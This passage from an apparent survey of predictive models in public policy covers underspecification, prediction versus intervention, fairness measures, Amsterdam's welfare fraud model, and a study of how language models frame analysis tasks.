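A team can rule out a shortcut without lowering the test score if the model has other options that work equally well, but removing a shortcut that improves the score, as the ink marks do, makes the model less accurate on the test. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicted sudden kidney failure in hospital patients. Some versions depended heavily on when blood tests took place and which tests doctors ordered together, habits that differ between hospitals. In a preliminary experiment, a version without the time of day as an input did just as well on the standard test.

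D'Amour and colleagues probably underestimated the problem, since they mostly changed only the random seed and left alone the many other arbitrary choices that developers make. BERT and ResNet-50 are tiny by current standards, so the sizes of the effects measured on them do not carry over to the language models of 2026. The argument still applies to those models, because it requires only that the test leave some behaviour undetermined, and every finite test does.

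### When equally good models disagree about a person

Models with almost the same accuracy can also select different people, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues found with hospital data. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It appears even on a standard test, where any two of the 50 image classifiers disagreed on about 16% of the normal images although their overall scores were almost identical.

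*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such disagreements change real decisions. The researchers worked with a selective American university that had stopped requiring standardised test scores during the pandemic and wanted another signal to help its admissions officers decide where to focus. They built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same features and method, but one was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. The two-year model was slightly more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.81 on one set of applicants, but its older data might have been out of date, so the researchers considered the two models equally defensible.

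Both models scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applications. A random draw decided which score the officers saw, and they did not know which model it came from. The researchers could therefore compare the effects of higher and lower scores without inventing a bad score for anyone.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened, and the researchers found no clear effect among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

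The experiment is strong evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a modest one, since the results are compatible with a true effect of up to about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point increase would raise a typical applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

It is also unclear why the scores had so little effect. Officers may have discounted small differences between scores or paid the scores little attention. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but this doesn't show that the officers used the scores. The models were built to predict the officers' decisions, so good scores would match those decisions even if the officers never looked at them.

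The university's admissions process limited the scores' influence. No score admitted or rejected anyone automatically, and experienced officers also read essays and recommendation letters. Elsewhere, people have followed scores more closely. Lee and colleagues cite research on courts in Virginia, where higher risk scores led judges to give longer sentences. If our hospital automatically gave its 200 places to the patients with the highest predictions, every disagreement about who belongs in the top 200 would change who gets a nurse's call.

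## When a better prediction does not improve the decision

An accurate forecast helps people only if somebody acts on it and the action works. A team that builds a model to reduce school dropout or unemployment assumes that the obstacle is not knowing who is at risk. Sometimes this is true, but in other cases staff already know roughly who needs help and lack the money, the time or an effective way to help them.

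### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) makes the best case for treating policy questions as forecasting questions. It compares two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. He needs only a forecast, because umbrellas don't affect the weather and he already knows that one will keep him dry if it rains. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many important policy problems resemble the umbrella decision, and that machine learning suits them because it is designed to minimise prediction error.

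Let D be the decision, Y the outcome and Π the payoff. A change in the decision affects the payoff in two ways:

dΠ/dD = ∂Π/∂D + (∂Π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂D)

The term ∂Π/∂D is the value of the decision for a given outcome, such as staying dry when it rains. The rest is the value of changing the outcome. A forecast is enough to make the decision if the decision cannot change the outcome (∂Y/∂D is zero) and people already know what the decision is worth under each outcome. If carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of nuisance and getting soaked causes 10, carrying one is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 10%.

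Our hospital's weekly calls fail this test. The calls are meant to change patients' outcomes, but a forecast of days in hospital doesn't show how many of those days a call would prevent.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so a patient who soon dies of another cause benefits little from the operation. The researchers predicted which older Americans would die between one and 12 months after surgery. They estimated that operating on lower-risk patients in place of the 10% with the highest predicted risk of death would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit. The change would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

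About 79% of the patients who lost their operations would therefore have lived. Whether the operations should go to other patients instead depends on how much each group would benefit. Suppose 97% of the replacement patients would live. If everyone who survives benefits equally, the operations should go to the replacements. But if the high-risk patients are in so much more pain that a successful operation is worth one and a half times as much to them, their expected benefit is 0.79 × 1.5 ≈ 1.19, against 0.97 for the replacements, so they should keep their operations. The right choice changes because the benefits differ, even though the forecast is equally accurate in both cases.

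Prediction can be enough even when the action is meant to change the outcome. Liu and colleagues describe a programme in Los Angeles County that predicts who will become homeless and offers them a sizeable subsidy. If the subsidy would keep almost anyone housed, the main difficulty is identifying people at risk before they lose their homes.

### The people at greatest risk may not benefit most

Few programmes have a remedy that works for nearly everyone. Suppose tutoring cuts dropout from 60% to 55% in one group of students and from 30% to 15% in another. Tutoring 100 students from the high-risk group would prevent 5 dropouts, while tutoring 100 from the other group would prevent 15. In potential-outcomes notation, a risk model estimates E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help, but the benefit of help is the difference between E[Y(1) | X] and E[Y(0) | X].

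An American programme scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues report that the model predicted better than earlier models in other states, but that the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

Helping the people at greatest risk can still be the right policy. Many people believe that the worst-off have the strongest claim to help, even if others would gain more. Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. But a team that targets risk for moral reasons should say so, and should not assume that targeting risk also prevents the most harm.

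### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) rejects the approach more broadly. Wang and colleagues define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict people's futures and using the predictions to make decisions about them. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child welfare. They raise seven objections, and the last column of the table adds a condition that would weaken each one.

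| Objection | What goes wrong | When it matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention versus prediction | A correct forecast does not show which action will help | The action helps nearly everyone at risk |
| Target–construct mismatch | The recorded outcome differs from what people care about | The outcome is itself the concern, as death is for a life insurer |
| Distribution shift | The people or conditions in use differ from those in the data | The team has recent local data and keeps checking |
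| Limits to prediction | Much of a person's future depends on events nobody can foresee | Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse |
| Disparate performance | Errors fall more heavily on some groups | The groups have similar rates of the outcome |
| Lack of contestability | People cannot understand or challenge a decision | The model is simple and somebody reviews appeals |
| Goodhart's law | People change their behaviour to get a better score | The features are hard to manipulate |

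Wang and colleagues argue that all seven objections apply to every such system, because they come from steps that every project must take. This is most convincing for three of the objections, because forecasts of individual lives are always imperfect, training data always come from the past, and an ordinary risk model never estimates what an action would achieve. The strength of the other four varies more from case to case. The evidence is partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to how little companies disclose.

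They accept that how much justification a system needs depends on its use. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs very little. A government tool needs more, especially if it imposes a burden such as detention, has severe consequences or leaves people no alternative. For consequential uses, they want to require developers to answer all seven objections before deployment, so that critics no longer have to prove harm afterwards.

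A system can have all seven flaws and still be better than what it replaces. Liu and colleagues note that statistical predictions have matched or outperformed those of experts in decades of studies, and that organisations without a model often rely on crude eligibility rules. Wang and colleagues agree that the available alternatives matter and suggest several, including a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard and a set of simple categories, such as those American states used to distribute scarce COVID-19 vaccines. The states' rules put older people first because age strongly predicts the risk of death, but also gave priority to health workers, partly to recognise the risks they had taken. People could understand these rules, argue about them and plan around them.

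### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin has used a model of this kind at scale. Its Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, uses more than 40 features to estimate whether a pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It labels about 11% of pupils high-risk and 6% moderate-risk, and the state recommends that schools help the high-risk group first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied the system's predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders.

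The predictions were fairly good. On-time graduation rates were nearly 97% for pupils labelled low-risk, 83% for moderate-risk and below 70% for high-risk, and the AU-ROC was 0.80. The scores were less reliable for comparing racial groups. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White pupils scored about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. Since a low score meant high risk, a school starting with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first.

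Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped pupils by comparing those whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for the high-risk label. These pupils were almost identical except for the label, so the label would probably explain any jump in graduation rates at the cutoff. They estimated that being labelled high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the estimate used only 1,888 pupils, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the label may have had a large benefit or none. The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils far from the cutoff.

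Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about pupils' schools and districts, such as school size, average test scores and local income. They used each model to select the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk in a held-out group of about 40,000. Of the pupils selected by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected by the school and district model.

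The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If a programme raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 more graduates.

This conclusion depends on the programme helping both groups equally. If it instead helped one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time, the full model would lead to more extra graduates. Without the programme, 390 of every 1,000 pupils chosen by the full model would not graduate on time, compared with 320 of every 1,000 chosen by the simpler one. The programme would therefore produce about 49 extra graduates with the full model and 40 with the simpler one. The study could not establish which assumption is closer to the truth. Perdomo and colleagues note that the pupils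 chosen by the simpler model had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond better to help.

School and district data predict so well because Wisconsin is heavily segregated by income and race. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. A state that targets schools can also pay for smaller classes or better buildings, which it can't provide to one pupil at a time. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach is "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". But it overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their results to places such as New York City, where the social geography may be very different.

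### More accuracy or more places

Any organisation with limited resources has to choose between finding people more accurately and helping more of them. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, derive a formula for comparing the two. Let β be the share of the population that an organisation most wants to reach and α the share it has room to help. Let R² be the share of the variation in outcomes that its model explains. If outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, the share of the target group that it reaches is:

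V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a cutoff on a bell curve, and Φ₂ is the probability that two quantities with a correlation of √R² both fall below their cutoffs.

Suppose our hospital wants to reach the 1,000 patients in greatest need out of its 10,000. The formula gives the number it would reach:

| Model | With 200 places | With 300 places |
|---|---|---|
| None, places allocated at random | 20 | 30 |
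| R² = 0.2 | 83 | 115 |
| R² = 0.3 | 104 | 144 |
| Perfect | 200 | 300 |

A model with an R² of 0.2 lets the hospital reach four times as many patients as it would with no model. After that, raising R² to 0.3 would reach about 21 more, and adding 100 places would reach about 32 more. With 200 places, the hospital could reach at most 200 patients even with a perfect model. It could reach as many with its existing model if it had about 600 places.

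Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the ratio of the two gains the prediction-access ratio:

PAR = gain from more capacity / gain from better prediction

In this example the ratio is 32/21, or about 1.5. The hospital should therefore add the places unless they cost more than about 1.5 times as much as improving the model. The costs matter as much as the ratio, because a point of R² and a place on a programme have different prices. Places also cost money every year, while a better model may be mostly a one-off expense.

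Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that small improvements in accuracy help most when a model explains almost none of the variation in outcomes, or when it is nearly perfect and the programme has just enough places for everyone in the target group. Most public programmes operate between these extremes, where a small increase in the number of people they can serve usually helps more than an equally small improvement in accuracy.

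They checked this against the records of 274,515 German jobseekers, predicting how long each would be out of work. Their model had an R² of 0.15. An employment office that used it to select a quarter of jobseekers would reach 56% of those who went on to be unemployed for more than a year. To reach 75%, the office would have to select about 40% of jobseekers. A decision tree simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper had an R² only 5% lower and reached 1% to 8% fewer of the target group. An office could make up this loss by seeing slightly more people.

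The formula counts the people a programme reaches but does not measure whether reaching them helps. It also treats selecting the wrong person as harmless. That is reasonable for an offer of job advice but not for a fraud investigation, where more capacity would also mean accusing more innocent people.

### Testing the whole decision

Liu and colleagues argue that evaluation should measure how predictions affect people's decisions and the outcomes that result. The strongest method is to show staff a model's output for a random selection of cases and compare what happens in those cases with what happens in the rest. Recording both decisions and outcomes helps to locate a failure, because it shows whether staff ignored a good prediction or acted on it and the action didn't work.

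Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated bail decisions that followed an algorithm's predictions and found that crime of every kind could fall while the share of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail also fell. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Liu and colleagues describe, judges making bail decisions saw a risk score in a random selection of cases over 30 months. The score made little difference to their decisions overall, and outcomes changed little as a result. The two studies used different algorithms, but a simulation in which decisions follow the predictions cannot show what judges will do with them. In a trial of a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

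When an organisation can't randomise, it can compare people on either side of a cutoff, as Perdomo and colleagues did, or compare outcomes before and after introducing a model. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker because other things often change at the same time. Pretrial detention fell by 67% after New Jersey adopted algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, but it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from that of wider criminal justice reforms.

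Some trials have found benefits. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that an advising programme guided by student data raised graduation by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the data and the advising together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed, but it does show that predictions can be part of a programme that works when somebody acts on them. Evidence from schools is weaker. A one-year trial of early warning systems in 73 schools found a small reduction in chronic absence and, according to *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), less course failure. Perdomo and colleagues note that the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grade averages.

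Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, are more optimistic. They calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each produced large benefits at no net cost to the government. They recommend more development and careful evaluation, but do not conclude that governments should necessarily expand these particular projects.

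Expanding a project can remove the conditions that made it work. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but was ineffective in a larger trial. The charity that ran it had limited staff, and patients waited longer for help as more of them joined.

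## Assumptions inside fairness measures and corrections

Many of the failures described so far hurt some groups more than others. A team that discovers such a gap may choose a fairness measure, a number that compares how a system treats different groups, and adjust the model until the number looks acceptable. But these measures and corrections also depend on assumptions, such as that the recorded outcomes are right or that the groups are alike. If an assumption is false, the correction can leave the harm in place or move it to other people.

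### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Let A be a person's group, D the decision (1 if the system selects the person) and Y the recorded outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) defines several common fairness measures in this notation. Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, requires P(D = 1 | A = a) to be the same for every group a. Equalised odds, or equal error rates, requires P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) to be the same for every group, both among people with the outcome (y = 1) and those without it (y = 0).

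| | Equal selection rates | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| What must be equal | The share of each group that the system selects | The share selected among people with the recorded outcome, and the share selected among people without it |
| Assumption about the labels | None, because the measure does not use them | They record the true outcome in every group |
| Assumption about the groups | They are alike in what matters for the decision, or the system should treat them as if they were | They may differ, and a recorded difference is an acceptable reason to select more people from one group |

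The two measures can give conflicting results, as they did for the health service with incomplete records. Its model matched the records perfectly, so its error rates were equal, but it selected 20% of group A and 10% of group B. If group B has another 50 people whose need nobody recorded, the equal error rates are misleading and the gap in selection rates is a useful warning. If only 50 people in group B need care, the gap is harmless, and closing it would require the service to flag 50 people who don't need care or leave out 50 who do.

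Both measures also rest on a moral assumption about who is entitled to what. Requiring equal selection rates assumes that a "yes" is equally good for everyone who gets it. In an example from Baumann, a loan is worth +10 to a person who repays it and −5 to a person who defaults. Suppose a bank approves half the applicants in each of two groups, and 90% of the borrowers in the first group repay but only 60% in the second. The average borrower gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 in the first group and 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 in the second, which is less than half as much even though the selection rates are equal.

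A team can also reach equality by treating the better-off group worse. If a hospital's model misses 10% of ill patients in one group and 30% in another, missing 30% in both would close the gap without helping anyone. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

### Two beliefs about the data

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) explain why researchers propose such different corrections. They argue that a fair procedure has to start from a belief about how a construct, such as ability, relates to its proxy, such as a test score.

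"What you see is what you get" is the belief that the data show people more or less as they are. "We're all equal" is the belief that the groups are actually alike, so any gap between them in the data comes from how the data were made. A college that holds the first belief will trust its applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that the test's verbal questions work differently for African-American students, which is a reason to doubt that belief.

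Each belief justifies a different correction. If the data show people as they are, a college should treat applicants with similar records similarly. Suppose two applicants differ by 2 points in true ability, the test changes the gap between any two applicants by at most 1 point, and the admissions formula changes it by at most 1 more. Their final ratings can then differ by at most 4 points, so people who are truly similar get similar ratings. If the groups are alike in true ability, even if the data differ, the college should equalise the groups' results. Friedler and colleagues prove that doing so prevents the whole process from separating groups that started out the same.

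A fairness measure does harm when its assumption about the groups is wrong. If a test understates one group's ability, treating similar scores similarly passes the error on to the decisions. If the groups differ in ability, equalising their results discriminates against the more able group, whose members get worse decisions than less able members of the other group. A test may also exaggerate a real difference. Suppose two groups have average abilities of 70 and 65, but a flawed test gives averages of 70 and 55. A college that trusts the scores overstates the gap by 10 points, and one that equalises the groups ignores a real gap of 5.

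*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that people mistake this disagreement for a conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. Someone who trusts the data can also use a group measure, such as calibration. The health-cost software was roughly calibrated for cost but not for illness.

Evidence cannot always show which belief is right. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that developers usually can't measure the true outcome (reoffending, for example, rather than arrest), so they must assume something about it. "We're all equal" can also be a policy. A college might accept that its test scores are accurate but decide not to penalise applicants for gaps caused by bad schools or poverty. Baumann describes a version of this view in which groups have equal potential but differ in skills because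 their lives have been unequal. Checking the test's accuracy could not refute the college's decision, because it is a value judgement about which disadvantages a college should make up for.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that fairness researchers state their mathematical assumptions carefully but leave their moral ones unstated and undefended. A proof may show that a method gives the highest accuracy possible for a given gap between groups. Concluding that a bank should use the method also requires assuming that this kind of accuracy is worth preserving and that a smaller gap is fairer, and the proof supports neither assumption.

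Cooper and Abrams mainly criticize the common claim that fairness and accuracy are inherently in conflict. They do not dispute the mathematics behind it. The most accurate model that meets a fairness requirement cannot be more accurate than the best of all possible models, and the same is true of any other requirement.

Cooper and Abrams object to researchers' usual practice of measuring accuracy by agreement with recorded labels, because those labels can reflect past discrimination. In the United States, lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely to default. A model that corrects this will disagree with the records and appear less accurate. Cooper and Abrams argue that the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy is, in such a case, between fairness and agreement with past unfair decisions.

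The health service's figures support them if group B's records are incomplete. A model that finds everyone in need then scores five percentage points lower against the records, but this apparent loss of accuracy is actually a gain. If the records are complete, however, flagging 100 people in each group produces 50 false alarms, and the loss is real. Their argument therefore refutes the claim that fairness and accuracy inherently conflict, but not the weaker claim that they sometimes do. Even when they do, the conflict may be small. Baumann cites work by Rodolfa and colleagues that found negligible trade-offs in several public-policy projects.

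Cooper and Abrams find other moral premises in this research. A study of bail decisions assumed that policymakers want the greatest immediate benefit, which leaves out the possibility that jailing someone now makes a later arrest more likely. Other researchers propose to improve both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data about disadvantaged groups. They treat data collection as harmless, although governments have often used it to watch those groups. One such study did account for the burden of revealing each piece of information, but assumed it was the same for everyone, although revealing one's gender identity can be far more harmful for a transgender person than for other people.

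These objections show only that the premises need a defence. *Where Is the Normative Proof*, an earlier paper by Cooper (2020), said that collecting extra data on disadvantaged groups would almost certainly be unfair for mortgages but might be tolerable in healthcare. That is a moral judgement too, and a person who can't get a mortgage because the bank knows too little about them might reject it. The same paper criticises a proposal to choose fairness measures by surveying the public, because the proposal assumes that people judge fairness well and agree about it. Americans' long dispute over affirmative action, which aims to raise the share of disadvantaged groups in universities and jobs, suggests that people don't agree.

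Both papers recommend stating moral premises openly and then varying them to see whether the conclusion still holds. Multiverse analysis similarly repeats a fairness evaluation under many defensible technical choices.

### When the label itself is wrong

Baumann and colleagues simulated what happens when a team applies these corrections to flawed data. They generated 100,000 imaginary people in two equal groups, so they knew each person's true outcome. With no bias in the data, a model trained to predict the outcome was 86% accurate and selected 43% of each group.

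In one scenario, men and women are equally creditworthy, but bank clerks are more lenient with men who pay late. The bank's records therefore understate women's creditworthiness:

recorded creditworthiness = true creditworthiness − β × A + random noise

Here A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and β is the size of the penalty. The model trained on these records became less accurate against the true outcomes as β grew. No correction that used the recorded label equalised the groups' true error rates.

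Suppose 100 men and 100 women would repay a loan, but the records show this for all of the men and only 60 of the women. A model that approves 90% of the recorded good payers in each group, and nobody else, approves 90 men and 54 women. It passes the test for equal treatment of good payers, but it rejects 46 women who would have repaid, compared with 10 men.

Two corrections that ignore the label did work in this scenario. One was equal selection rates, and the other was to withhold the person's sex from the model. But neither worked in all the scenarios the researchers tried:

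| What is wrong with the data | Effect of equalising selection rates | Effect of leaving out group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment records penalise all women equally | Removes the gaps | Removes the gaps |
| Repayment records penalise low-paid women and favour high-paid women | Equalises selection but barely changes the other gaps | Removes the gaps |
| Test scores understate one group's ability | Little to correct, because the model uses group membership to adjust the scores | Creates gaps and lowers accuracy |
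| Past disadvantage has lowered one group's actual ability | Equalises selection but lowers accuracy and widens gaps in some other measures | No effect |

Leaving out a person's sex worked in the lending scenarios because nothing else in the simulated data was related to it. A real bank's records would include clues to sex, such as occupation, and a model could learn much of the same penalty from them. Equalising selection rates worked in the first row because the penalty was the same for every woman, which the researchers acknowledge is a result of how they built the simulation.

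A bank also couldn't tell from its data which row applied to it. Baumann notes that a real disadvantage and a faulty measurement leave very similar patterns in the records but call for different corrections. The simulations show that a correction can meet its target exactly without making the people it was meant to help any better off. They use only a handful of variables, so they can't be used to estimate how often each case occurs.

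### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair system. Its Smart Check model was meant to flag welfare applications for investigation if they might contain errors or fraud. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives the aims as fewer needless investigations and fewer people receiving benefits they are not entitled to. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examined the code and the results.

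The city chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it produced its results. The model used 15 features, such as income, assets and housing, none of which recorded a person's sex or ethnic background. The labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that deciding which applications were "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation.

Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

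| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Share wrongly flagged among those it flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

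The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants according to the top three measures, but Dutch applicants according to the false discovery rate. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency.

The measures conflict for a reason that simple algebra makes clear. Let s be a group's selection rate and p the share of the group whose applications merit investigation. There are two ways to calculate the false positive share, so:

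s × false discovery rate = (1 − p) × false positive rate

If the selection rate, false discovery rate and false positive rate were each the same in both groups, and above zero, then p, the share of applicants labelled as meriting investigation, would have to be the same too. The figures in the table imply that this share was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so the city could not have equalised all three rates. A more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once, so the algebra does not support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing the gap on one measure always increases it on another.

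Friedler and colleagues' two beliefs differ on whether the 47% and 60% were real. The applications may have differed, or caseworkers may have been quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants. The city's correction was closer to the second explanation. It gave more weight in training to Western applicants who had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. Suppose the records contain 100 people from each group, and that 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants merited investigation. Multiplying the 40 by 1.25 and the 60 by 0.83 makes each count as about 50, as if the groups had been alike.

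Before the correction, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. But the gap in the false discovery rate had grown substantially, as had the gap between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not tried to correct.

The city then piloted the model on real applications in the summer of 2023 (June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the register). This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. In November 2023 the city announced it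 would shelve the pilot. It ended the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

The pilot probably led to too many investigations because the score needed to trigger a flag was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. Raising the score would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance, because the pilot lasted only a few months. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned totals. They could not reproduce all of their own earlier figures exactly, but the results broadly matched the city's internal reports. Both the city and the journalists judged the pilot a failure.

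### What a fairness calculation leaves out

A fairness measure covers only what is inside the model. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues named five "traps", or errors people make when they separate a technical system from the society around it. The last column of the table applies each trap to welfare checks.

| Trap | The error | How it could arise in welfare checks |
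|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that is supposed to be fair | A city equalises the model's flags but not the decisions of the staff who act on them |
| Portability | Assuming that a solution for one setting will suit another | A hospital copies the city's measure, although a mistaken flag there brings extra care instead of an investigation |
| Formalism | Treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness | Wrongful flags are evenly spread, but applicants have no way to challenge them |
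| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a new tool changes the people and organisations that use it | Caseworkers stop looking closely at applications the model did not flag |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer must involve technology | A city builds a model to catch mistakes that a clearer form would have prevented |

Cooper and Abrams consider the accuracy trade-off an example of the framing trap, because it treats a single decision in isolation from what came before and after. Amsterdam guarded against some of these errors by training staff not to rely too heavily on the model and requiring several employees to review a case before anyone lost a benefit. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. Better fairness calculations could not have answered people who objected to being scored at all. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed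 in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place, and argues that preventing discrimination means addressing its causes rather than adding an optimisation step afterwards.

### Whether human judgement hides the same choices

Defenders of fairness measures can reply that caseworkers also make unwritten assumptions about who deserves suspicion. A city choosing between the false positive share and the false discovery rate must at least say whose burden it cares about, and critics can then dispute the choice. This is why Friedler and colleagues wanted to make such beliefs explicit.

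Amsterdam provides some evidence for the reply. When the city measured its existing process, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Without the comparison, officials might have kept assuming that human judgement was neutral or biased in the same way as the model. The measurements also gave them a reason to stop using the model.

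But a model exposes nothing unless somebody measures it and publishes the result. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code designed to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Putting a moral question in mathematical form can also discourage debate because, as Cooper and Abrams argue, it gives the answer an authority it may not deserve. And a city could expose the same choices without subjecting anyone to a new model, by having a second team recheck a random sample of caseworkers' decisions and count the errors for each group.

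## When AI systems formulate the problem

In the cases so far, people decided what to predict and which records to use. Analysts now often ask a language model to write the whole analysis, which means it has to make any choices the request leaves open. Someone might ask for a model that predicts which children will be reported to a welfare agency again. The request doesn't specify whether the prediction should assume that nobody investigates the first report, but the code has to be written one way or the other.

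### Code that answers a different question

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models deal with decision dependency, the effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes. They chose this problem partly because it has a concrete remedy, which is to train only on people who did not receive the intervention. In August 2026 they tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in September they added five newer ones.

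Each request was for Python code and included a task description, a list of the dataset's columns and ten example rows. There were seven versions of the request. The least detailed gave no guidance about the target, and the most detailed stated the target, the assumption needed to estimate it and the procedure. Each model answered each version 30 times for each of four datasets, two of which were about child welfare, which produced 9,240 responses.

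The researchers used another language model to judge whether the code followed a procedure that could estimate the outcome without the intervention. They did not run the code. One of the researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with this judge on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models. The table shows the share of responses with suitable code.

| What the code should predict | Older models, no guidance | Newer models, no guidance | Older models, plain description | Newer models, plain description |
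|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of another report if nobody investigates a call | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Cost of a patient's care without a care programme | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| A jobseeker's earnings without job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. Of the 34 suitable child-welfare responses from newer models without guidance, 24 came from Claude Opus 5.5 and seven from Claude Fable 5.1. The other three models produced three in 90 attempts. Results also varied when the researchers repeated a request, so an analyst who asked Fable 5.1 once would have had about a one in four chance of getting suitable code.

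Many responses described the problem without fixing it. In 57% of the newer models' unguided child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned that investigations affect later reports, but the code trained on all the calls. The same mismatch occurred in 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses.

Some of these may not have been mistakes. The unguided child-welfare request asked for a prediction of whether a child was "re-referred", and the code did predict that. In 63 of the 86 mismatched child-welfare responses, the explanation also warned that the predictions were not estimates of risk without an investigation. In healthcare, only 25 of the 60 mismatched responses included such a warning. A careful reader could act on the warning, but someone who looked only at the code's test score would see a good score for the wrong quantity.

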